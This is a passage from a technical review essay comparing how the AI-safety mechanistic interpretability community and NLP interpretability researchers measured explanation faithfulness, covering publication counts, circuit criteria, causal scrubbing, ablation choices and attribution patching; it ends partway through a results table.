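A count from inside the safety community suggests that in 2022 it accounted for a small part of the research on network internals. *Toward Transparent AI*, by Räuker and colleagues, surveyed that research in 21 subsections. A co-author later counted one subsection about circuits and four made up in significant part of work by safety researchers. This co-author, the critic who listed the "reinvented" ideas in early 2023, was arguing that the community read too narrowly. The count also gives small and large topics equal weight.

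Mechanistic research has grown quickly since then. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) extracted keywords from 80,814 main-track papers at ACL, CVPR (the main computer vision conference), ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, spread over three of the five conferences. The conferences also grew, but the topic's share of all papers still rose from about 0.1% to 0.5%. The keyword "interpretability" on its own also rose, to 4.4 times its 2022 level by 2025.

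Khanbayov and Kurban think mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. Their method for spotting rising topics has a mixed record. Using data up to 2022, it flagged 71 topics, of which 19 later at least tripled. Their counts also leave out workshops, where much mechanistic work first appears, and they depend on authors' choice of words. If an NLP researcher started calling the same kind of work "mechanistic" in 2025, the count would rise without any change in the research.

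Other searches give very different totals. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" returned 1,963 for 2024 alone. They warn that the database doesn't list blogs or forums, and that some researchers do mechanistic work without knowing the term. *Mechanist* (2026) describes a collection of about 13,000 studies of neural mechanisms. The collection covers many years and includes some blogs, but it is larger mainly because its compilers selected papers by relevance and did not require a particular phrase.

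There are even fewer figures for workshops. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, their proposal for the 2026 ICML meeting, that more than 600 people attended the previous workshop, at NeurIPS 2025. They don't say how many papers were submitted. Belinkov said that BlackboxNLP had been the largest NLP workshop for several years but gave no number, so the two can't be compared. Attendance would be weak evidence anyway, since NLP researchers also go to the mechanistic workshops.

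### Why these counts miss the separation

Mosbach and colleagues' citation graph includes only ACL and EMNLP papers, papers that cite them, and papers they cite. It omits forum posts that have no citation links to ACL or EMNLP papers, which are the posts a cut-off community would write. The graph would therefore look well connected even if the two groups had ignored each other completely. The team acknowledges that its starting set excludes machine-learning conferences, LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and Anthropic's articles. The set also excludes BlackboxNLP.

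Reviews of safety research have a similar gap. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed work, so it omits preprints and the forums, which it describes as central to certain communities. This excludes most of what the mechanistic community wrote before mid-2023.

Topic labels don't reliably show which community a paper comes from. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 761 interpretability papers as safety research, 34.9% of all the safety papers it counts between 2020 and 2025. But under the test that Saphra and Wiegreffe propose, a paper's community depends on how its lead authors entered the field, which a title or abstract rarely includes. Two papers on attention heads can therefore have the same label and come from different communities.

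Saphra's finding that far more ICML 2020 papers cited CVPR than any ACL conference comes closer, because it at least measures who cites whom. But the count covers all of machine learning in a single year, before the circuits researchers started working on language, and many of those authors had no reason to cite work on language. The count is useful as a baseline, because a mechanistic researcher who overlooked ACL papers in 2022 may have been following a habit common throughout machine learning. The neglect would then be less specific to the safety community than the complaints implied.

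### How to measure it directly

No study of citations or co-authorship between the two groups seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest comparable study covers a different divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, using keywords to classify each author as safety, ethics or mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp.

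They also checked how much of the pattern chance could explain by keeping the network of co-authors fixed, shuffling the labels at random and measuring again, 1,000 times. In the real network, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with an expected 21.5% with shuffled labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps, but this is weak evidence of a fragile bridge because the figure was 52.9% with shuffled labels. Most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network and would appear between almost any two groups.

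Roytburg and Miller treat interpretability as a safety topic and leave out preprints and forums, so their data can't settle how far the two communities have grown apart. A study that could settle this would need to cover both groups' writing: ACL and BlackboxNLP papers, machine-learning conference and workshop papers, preprints, Anthropic's articles and forum posts. It would also need to count hyperlinks as citations. The collection behind *Mechanist* could supply some of this material, though someone would have to check that it includes older NLP work that uses different terms.

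The next step is to label authors by their route into the field before looking at their reference lists. Otherwise a researcher might be placed on the NLP side for citing ACL papers, which would make the result circular. People who belong to both communities, such as Geiger, need their own category. Such cases could change the result considerably, since 51% of authors in the safety–ethics network had mixed records.

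The main measure would then be a ratio, calculated for each year and in each direction:

citation ratio = share of references that go to the other group ÷ share expected if authors took no account of community

To estimate the expected share, the researchers would replace each reference with a random earlier work on the same topic, of similar age and with a similar number of citations. Suppose mechanistic papers from one year contain 1,000 references to earlier interpretability research, of which 100 are to NLP work, and 400 of the random replacements would be NLP work. The ratio of the actual share to the expected share is then 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. A ratio of 1 would give no sign of separation. People would have to match the topics by content, because a keyword search would not match "entanglement" with "superposition" and so would hide the neglect the study is meant to detect.

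Other machine-learning papers on language models would serve as a control. If the ratio for mechanistic papers from 2021 and 2022 were far below 1, and clearly below that of the control papers, the complaints of 2023 would be correct and the fault specific to mechanistic work. If both ratios were equally low, the fault would be common to machine learning in general. A rise in the mechanistic papers' ratio after 2023 would support the convergence that Barez and colleagues describe, and the co-authorship network could show whether the increase came from new collaborations or only from longer reference lists.

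## What each community accepted as a good explanation

Whether either community would have accepted the other's results depends on what each counted as a good explanation. Citation counts can show how often the two groups read each other, but not whether they shared these standards. Between 2019 and 2022, both communities wrote down explicit tests for explanations, and "faithfulness" was the central word in both.

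### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that NLP papers often confused two properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons the model never used, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought this might be the worst case. Researchers later applied the same distinction to the reasoning that language models write out.

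Human ratings can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. A practical benefit is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the model at the right moments and do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also ruled out tests that rely on the correct answers, because a faithful method has to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

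They proposed no test of their own, but sorted the existing ones by three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse these assumptions. Circuits researchers practically begin by rejecting the first. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues write in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that a common motive for the field is the idea that many different algorithms can solve the same task.

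By 2020, researchers in this literature usually constructed a counterexample to one of the assumptions and concluded that some method was unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected researchers to keep finding counterexamples indefinitely, because an explanation is simpler than the model and must leave something out. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked researchers to assess degrees of faithfulness instead, which might differ between tasks or kinds of input.

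### Removing words

The third assumption underlies two scores that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed for explanations that pick out words. Their benchmark contains seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. Agreement with those passages measures plausibility. For faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete words and run the model again:

comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without the chosen words)

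sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(chosen words alone)

Here *p* is the probability of the model's original prediction. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the full film sentence, 0.40 without "incredible" and "enjoyed", and 0.90 for those two words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency 0.05. An explanation containing only "incredible" might do almost as well on sufficiency but would be less comprehensive, because the remaining text would still include "enjoyed", which supports the same prediction.

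Attribution methods score words without selecting any, so DeYoung and colleagues took the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. For film reviews, they applied three methods to the same classifier and used random scores as a baseline.

| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
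|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agreed best with people, while LIME did best on both faithfulness scores but barely beat random scores on agreement. The method that ranked highest on plausibility therefore did not rank highest on faithfulness, even for the same model and texts. LIME may have had an advantage on faithfulness because it works the way those scores are computed, by altering the text and recording how the prediction changes. DeYoung and colleagues presented the scores as a starting point and did not claim they were the best possible.

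### Removing attention heads

The best-known criteria on the mechanistic side come from five researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, wanted to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that works in three main steps:

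1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the final "to", other heads pick up this record and steer the last group of heads away from "John".
3. The last group, the name mover heads, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the model's raw output score for the wrong name from its score for the right one, then averaging the difference over many such sentences. This average, which they called *F*, was 3.56 for the full model *M*. A difference of 3.56 on a single prompt means that "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John".

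To run the circuit *C* alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves what these sentences share, such as their grammar, but loses the information about which name is repeated. They then set three criteria, in which *K* is a set of heads from the circuit and ∖ means "without":

- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| should be small.
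- Completeness: |*F*(*C*∖*K*) − *F*(*M*∖*K*)| should be small for every *K*.
- Minimality: for every head *v* in the circuit there should be some *K* for which |*F*(*C*∖(*K*∪{*v*})) − *F*(*C*∖*K*)| is large.

The circuit scored 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56. The match is looser in terms of probability, since the circuit makes the right name about 22 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with about 35 times for the full model. The result also depends on parts of the model outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues left all the feedforward layers running, and when they removed every one after the first, the model's average lead fell to −1.1, which put the wrong name ahead.

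A surprising result led Wang and colleagues to the completeness criterion. When they removed the three name mover heads, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over their function. A circuit that omits these backup heads can be faithful and still wrongly predict how the model would respond to damage. A smaller circuit of this kind was about as faithful as the full one, but when they removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads, the model kept working in cases where the smaller circuit failed. The full circuit passed these tests but failed a harder one, a search that removed heads one at a time to make the gap between circuit and model as wide as possible. The gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead, and the smaller circuit did similarly badly.

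Minimality was easier to satisfy. With three related heads already removed, removing one of the induction heads lowered the circuit's lead from 2.12 to 0.97, a drop equal to 32% of the full model's lead. For the weakest backup heads, the lead fell from 0.45 to 0.41, about 1% of the full model's lead. One entry in the first version of the table is inconsistent with the rest of the paper. It starts from a lead of 2.62, but with no other head removed, the circuit should start from 3.10.

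The researchers also used their explanation to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by looking for the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should confuse it. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" lowered the rate to 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors. This evidence differs in kind from scores obtained by removing parts of the model, although Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

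### Which criteria correspond

The completeness criterion for circuits contains both ERASER scores as special cases. If *K* is empty, completeness reduces to faithfulness, which measures whether the circuit is enough by itself, as sufficiency does for the chosen words. If *K* is the whole circuit, completeness compares an empty circuit with the rest of the model. An empty circuit can't do the task, so the gap is small only if the rest of the model can't do it either. Comprehensiveness applies the same test to a text with its chosen words removed.

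| Question | Words (ERASER) | Heads (circuit paper) |
|---|---|---|
| Is the chosen part enough by itself? | Sufficiency | Faithfulness |
| Does the answer disappear without it? | Comprehensiveness | Completeness, with the whole circuit removed |
| Does it respond to partial damage as the model does? | No score | Completeness, with any part of the circuit removed |
| Does it contain anything unnecessary? | No score; the number of words is fixed | Minimality |

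The main addition is the requirement about partial damage, which can expose backup mechanisms that the two extremes miss. Wang and colleagues could only sample the possible subsets, because 26 heads have more than 67 million. Minimality rules out the trivial solution of counting the whole network as the circuit, which would be perfectly faithful and complete. DeYoung and colleagues avoid the equivalent problem by fixing how many words an explanation may include.

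The circuit paper falls short of the NLP guidelines in one respect. *F* measures the lead of the *correct* name, so it depends on the correct answers, which Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep out of the evaluation. This mattered little in the original study, where the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. But *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (May 2026), which still used the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model. A faithful circuit should fail on the same prompts as the model, and an average lead doesn't show whether it does.

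The two sets of criteria are similar, but it's unclear whether one came from the other. Wang and colleagues cite "Attention is not Explanation", a well-known NLP paper from 2019, for the warning that explanations can mislead, so that general lesson carried over. They don't cite ERASER or Jacovi and Goldberg, and there is no evidence showing whether they knew this work. Neither set includes a check on whether the same analysis would also find an explanation in a network with random weights.

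### Two tests of a hypothesis about internals

A list of important attention heads is a weak explanation if it leaves out what each head computes. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing test a stronger kind of claim, in which a researcher proposes an algorithm and matches its steps to parts of the network. Stanford researchers working on language developed causal abstraction, and Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing.

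Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain their method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y* at some place *L* and then adds *z*. To test this, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at *L* with its value from (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, *L* now holds 4 + 5, and the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis is exactly true of *L* only if the network gives the predicted answer for every ordered pair of inputs. With numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and therefore a million pairs.

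*Causal Scrubbing*, a series of forum posts from Redwood Research in 2022, would start with the same hypothesis but permit only replacements that should leave the behaviour intact if the hypothesis is true. For (1, 2, 3), the value at *L* could come from (2, 1, 8), because 2 + 1 equals 1 + 2, and the output should still be 6. Anything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant may come from any input. The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run.

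Causal abstraction predicts a particular new answer, while causal scrubbing predicts that performance won't change. If the hypothesis omits a pathway that carries *x* + *y*, the output will change less than it should under causal abstraction, and performance will fall under causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing gives one number for the whole explanation, but it compares averages, so errors on different inputs can cancel out.

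Geiger and colleagues applied their method to a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, where both contain words such as "every", "no" and "not". A BERT model got 88.5% of test examples right and a recurrent network got 46.3%. The swaps showed that BERT partly followed the logical steps used to construct the examples, while the recurrent network did not. Geiger and colleagues argued that older methods could not have established this. Probes can't test causes, and an attribution method reduces a place in the network to one number, so it can't distinguish two places that do different jobs. But their own method requires the researcher to guess where in the network each step takes place. A wrong guess can miss a structure that is there, as Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out.

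Redwood Research tested an account of how a small transformer checks whether brackets are balanced. The account recovered between 72% and 88% of the model's performance, with the lowest figure for the most detailed version. For induction heads in a two-layer model, the simple two-head account, which completes "Marta" with "Novak", recovered only 35%. Redwood raised this to 86% by letting the second head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding other pathways. The two-head mechanism evidently exists, but it explains less than half of what these heads contribute on ordinary text.

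A high score doesn't prove an explanation right, either. The method can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an explanation that ignores heads that make the right answer less likely, as some heads in the "Mary" and "John" circuit do.

Causal scrubbing doesn't simply duplicate causal abstraction, but Redwood's treatment of earlier work was thin. The main post discusses ablation, causal tracing and another organisation's ideas about heuristic arguments, but doesn't mention Geiger, even in its footnotes. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a separate write-up by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, says there "hasn't been much work" on how well an interpretation explains a phenomenon. This was fair for the circuits literature but not for NLP. At least one member of the team probably knew of Geiger's work,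 because Buck Shlegeris co-wrote both the causal scrubbing posts and the circuit paper, which cites Geiger's work from 2021.

Shlegeris later assessed causal scrubbing in a comment under the post, speaking only for himself. He thought its main contribution was a set of negative results, which led Redwood to give up interpretability within months. He suspected that few others had adopted it because it was tedious to implement and made their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that researchers had used it on several very small models, where one explanation held up quite well. Shlegeris now wanted to judge methods by their performance on practical tasks. This is reasonable, but it replaces faithfulness with a different standard, as the example of the highlighted punctuation marks shows.

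The theory lasted longer, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it in *Causal Abstraction* as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. They define the field's explanations as algorithms that people can understand and that faithfully simplify the network. They no longer require the algorithm to match the network perfectly. Instead, they measure how closely it matches with interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. This is close to the graded faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for.

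### Scores that depend on the ablation

All these tests remove or replace something, so they may put the model in a state that never occurred in training. A film review cut down to "Incredible enjoyed" is odd text, and a classifier may react to the oddness as well as to the missing words. DeYoung and colleagues reuse the trained model but mention an alternative, ROAR, which retrains the model after each deletion. Retraining makes the shortened texts familiar, but the scores then describe the retrained models instead of the original. Setting an attention head's output to zero is just as artificial, because later parts of the network may rely on its usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used averages. Redwood Research objected that the network may never produce the average either, and took values from other inputs. Even these can form combinations that no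 real input would produce.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, measured how much such decisions matter. They identified six:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to replace a part's whole output or only one of its connections
- what value to insert
- at which word positions to insert it
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a corrupted one
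- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven well-known studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

For the "Mary" and "John" circuit, the original score was 87%. When Miller and colleagues replaced connections instead of whole heads, at the word positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This result is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of connections, so this test most closely matches their claim. Scores fell when Miller and colleagues inserted values from single sentences instead of averages, and again when they ignored word positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

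A circuit's score also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. If the full model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. Scores on single prompts also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

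To find out why the choices matter, Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". Its attention head relies on information about position, which is the same for every input. Replacing this information with the value from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection that carries it looks unnecessary, but replacing it with zero breaks the program, which makes the connection look essential. An earlier study had tested three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used values from other inputs, but had scored them against the circuit defined by using zeros. None recovered it fully. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit defined by using values from other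 inputs, and each recovered it perfectly.

They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. When activations are replaced with zeros, the "Mary" and "John" circuit has to include whatever makes the model predict a name at all. When they are replaced with averages, the circuit only needs the parts that select between the names. This explains some of the disagreement between scores, but not all of it. The score also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average, and a difference in the task doesn't explain that.

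Miller and colleagues cite both Jacovi and Goldberg and a report on the first BlackboxNLP workshop, and accept that faithfulness comes in degrees. By 2024, at least some circuits researchers had adopted this view and knew where it came from.

Later work made the tests stricter. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, presented at NeurIPS 2024, applies formal statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests assess whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed the minimality test, but two of the six circuits could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

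The same problem affects explanations based on sparse autoencoders, which stand in for the model's own activations. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active directions before and after. In GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left about 11 of the 20 unchanged on average across layers, and a full paraphrase left about 5. They treat this as a sign of unfaithfulness. That reading relies on Jacovi and Goldberg's second assumption, that similar inputs should receive similar explanations. But the assumption holds only if the model treats the two sentences alike, and a single synonym changed its predicted next word in 21% of cases. Ladner and Althoff therefore computed a guaranteed limit on how far an autoencoder can depart from the model across a range of rewordings. Special training lowered the limit by about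 90%, but only two or three of the 20 directions were guaranteed to stay among the most active.

### Attempts at common standards

By 2026, researchers from both communities were calling the lack of shared tests a problem. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey in the NLP journal *Computational Linguistics*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) find that most studies share no theoretical foundation and evaluate their results in ad hoc ways. Their team includes Belinkov and Bau as well as Samuel Marks of Anthropic. They propose sorting methods by the kind of internal part each treats as a cause, such as a neuron, an attention head or a direction, and developing standard evaluations suited to each purpose.

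Others doubt that one standard could serve every purpose. Williams and colleagues draw on the philosophy of science, where explanations of a cell and of a whole organ can both be correct. They argue that researchers should stop looking for a network's one true set of parts and judge each way of dividing it by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control. This fits the finding that researchers answer different questions with different ablations. An explanation can still be wrong about what the network does, whatever its purpose. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have defended qualitative research in a field whose aims are still unsettled.

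The most practical proposal is about how researchers check each other's work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026), a position paper at the ACL's main annual meeting, begins with two studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods were too inconsistent for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues think such confusion discourages people from using the findings in medicine and other areas where mistakes could do serious harm. They want a platform where researchers can post criticisms, replications and negative results at any time after publication. Experts would then turn the practices that work into guidelines, and another system would record which arguments each claim depends on.

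A platform could show anyone who builds on a result whether that result relies on zeros or averages, but it can't determine which is right for a given question.

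## Gradient and attention methods that crossed over

Chris Olah had wanted to set circuit analysis apart from saliency maps, but he also helped bring gradients back into circuit research. In early 2022, while Nanda was working at Anthropic, Olah suggested using gradients to approximate activation patching. Nanda finished the write-up, *Attribution Patching*, after leaving the company. Its central formula closely matches one that attribution researchers had already applied to pixels and words, and they had also described its weaknesses. Circuit researchers also rely heavily on attention weights, whose value as explanations NLP researchers had disputed in 2019.

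### One approximation for inputs and internals

Activation patching is slow because every swap needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues point out in *AtP* (2024) that a 1,024-token prompt involves about 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters.

Gradients offer a shortcut because a smooth curve looks almost straight over a short distance. In the film example, let *M* be the lead of "great" over "terrible" and let *a* be one activation, such as the output of an attention head at one word. If a researcher replaces *a* with *a*′, its value from the "horrible" sentence, the lead changes by roughly

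*M*(*a*′) − *M*(*a*) ≈ (*a*′ − *a*) · ∂*M*/∂*a*

The last term is the gradient at the original value. Suppose the activation has only two numbers, the swap changes them by −2 and +1, and their gradients are 0.5 and −0.2. The estimated change is then −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2. This method, called attribution patching, covers every activation in the model in three passes. One forward pass on each of the two sentences gives all the differences, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. For GPT-2 XL and a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda estimated that scoring every attention head at every position would be about 30,000 times faster this way.

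The older method, gradient times input, applies the same approximation to the input. Let *x* be the list of numbers that represents an input word, and let *x*′ be a baseline that stands for the word's absence:

*M*(*x*) − *M*(*x*′) ≈ (*x* − *x*′) · ∂*M*/∂*x*

If the baseline is zero, the right-hand side is the input multiplied by its gradient. Attribution patching replaces the input with an internal activation and the baseline with a second prompt. It also reverses the order of subtraction, which only flips the sign. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) trace the version with a baseline to a 2017 paper by Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues and call the two formulas "essentially identical".

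Applying the formula to internal parts was not new either. Kramár and colleagues cite papers from 2016 onwards that used similar estimates to prune networks by removing the parts that contribute least. One of them, by Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig in 2019, scored attention heads to decide which to remove. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) lists Michel's score alongside attribution patching as a gradient method for finding circuits. Kramár and colleagues also cite a 2021 paper by Nicola De Cao and colleagues, later published at BlackboxNLP, that used a related approach to interpret language models.

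An attribution patching score is easier to check than a saliency score. It estimates the result of an experiment that a researcher can run, whereas a saliency score for a pixel often has no agreed true value to compare it with. Nanda recommended attribution patching for exploration, with ordinary patching or causal scrubbing to confirm its findings. In exploration, false negatives are worse than false positives, because a researcher who patches the highest-scoring parts will soon discover which ones don't matter but will never test an important part that scored near zero.

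### When the gradient is zero

Attribution researchers already knew how such false negatives arise. In 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan illustrated the problem with a function that a network can compute with a single neuron:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The output equals *x* until *x* reaches 1, then stays at 1. Moving the input from 2 to 0 therefore lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the function is flat at *x* = 2, so its gradient there is 0, and the estimated change is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. Researchers call this problem saturation, and here it means that the method assigns zero importance to the only input, although that input determines the whole output.

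Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which replaces the gradient at one point with its average over the straight path between the baseline and the input:

score = (*x* − *x*′) × average gradient between *x*′ and *x*

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is ½, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is the total change in the function. For a function of one variable, the score always equals the total change, because that change is the sum of the small changes along the path. With several inputs, their scores add up to the total change.

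In practice, researchers average the gradient over a few points. With five evenly spaced ones, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, which is slightly too low but much better than zero.

The size of the error depends on the starting point. At *x* = 0 the gradient is 1, so the estimated effect of moving to *x* = 2 is 2, twice the true value. Nanda's post mainly describes patching activations from the original prompt into the altered one, with gradients from the altered run. Kramár and Hanna and their colleagues do the reverse. The same flat region can therefore hide a part's importance in one direction and exaggerate it in the other. Nanda thought the exaggeration was acceptable because a follow-up experiment would reveal it.

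Transformers have many flat regions, especially in attention. If only one key changes, a head's weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve in the attention score:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

Here *s* is the position's score relative to its competitors. At *s* = 8, the weight is about 0.9997. If a swap lowers *s* to −1, the weight falls to 0.27, a drop of 0.73. But the gradient at the starting point is only about 0.0003, so the estimated drop is 0.003. The estimate therefore misses that the head has shifted most of its attention away from the word.

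### How circuit researchers repaired the method

Nanda first compared attribution patching with activation patching on the "Mary" and "John" task (indirect object identification) in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys and values, but poor for the first feedforward layer and for the residual stream, the full vector at a position.

Layer normalisation causes part of the trouble with whole lists. It rescales each list to a standard length before the next part of the model uses it, so changing only the length has no effect at this step, and the gradient is correctly zero for tiny changes of that kind. Replacing the whole list is a large change that usually alters its direction too, and an estimate based on the gradient at the old value can be badly wrong.

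Attribution patching also can't detect parts that matter only in combination. If an output requires both A and B, and the altered run contains neither, restoring one of them does nothing. Ordinary patching of single parts has the same limitation, and Nanda argued that the approximation mostly fails where the original method does. Saturation is an exception. Nanda expected it to cause false negatives when an important attention weight started very close to 0 or 1, and invited others to look for them.

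Kramár and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, took up the invitation and tested the method on Pythia language models with up to 12 billion parameters. They ranked components by their true patching effects and by the estimated effects. Many of the attention components that the estimates wrongly ranked low were queries and keys. Swapping these would have changed an attention weight considerably, as expected if saturation caused the errors.

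To fix this, they calculated the new attention weights exactly and used gradients only for the rest of the model. In the example above, they would compute the drop of 0.73 directly and multiply it by the gradient of the output with respect to the weight. This adds less compute than two forward passes, and it removed most of the false negatives among attention components in one of their main tests.

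The second failure Kramár and colleagues studied was cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. They recalculated the gradients once for each layer, blocking that layer's contribution each time, and averaged the absolute values of the results. When the blocked layer carries the opposing effect, the neuron's score is large.

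The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The correction raised the estimates for three badly underrated neurons. The direct effect was more than 5 times the total effect in one and more than 12 times in another. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation between direct and indirect effects can't explain why it was underrated. The correction also mattered less when the team averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt.

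Even without corrections, attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than every alternative the team tried, such as patching random groups of components. The corrected version did better still, but it couldn't guarantee that it had found every important component. The team therefore added a statistical check that patches random groups of the low-scoring components and puts an upper limit on the effect of any that were missed. These results concern how well the methods ranked components, and the team did not measure how accurately they estimated the size of each effect.

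In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extended the approximation from components to the connections between them. Their method, edge attribution patching, scores every connection and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. They noticed an extreme case of the zero-gradient problem with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which earlier work on automatic circuit finding had recommended. This divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from their original values. Before any swap it is zero, which is its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and every connection receives a score of zero. Syed and colleagues therefore used other measures.

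Hanna and colleagues applied integrated gradients instead. They blended the two prompts' input embeddings in five steps, ran the model on each blend and averaged the gradients. They multiplied this average by the difference in activation, as in ordinary attribution patching. Because the blends differ from the original prompt, the method can also use Kullback–Leibler divergence.

They tested the change on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections by their count. A circuit scored 1 if it performed as well as the whole model did on the original prompts, and 0 if it performed no better than the whole model did on the altered prompts.

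| Task | Result of averaging the gradients |
|---|---|
| Receiver's name ("Mary" and "John") | No clear gain; both gradient methods levelled off near 0.6, while real patching passed 0.8 |
| Gendered pronouns after job titles | No clear gain; both exceeded 0.8, slightly behind real patching for small circuits |
| End year later than start year | Gain of about 0.1 for small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | Gain of at least 0.2 at every size |
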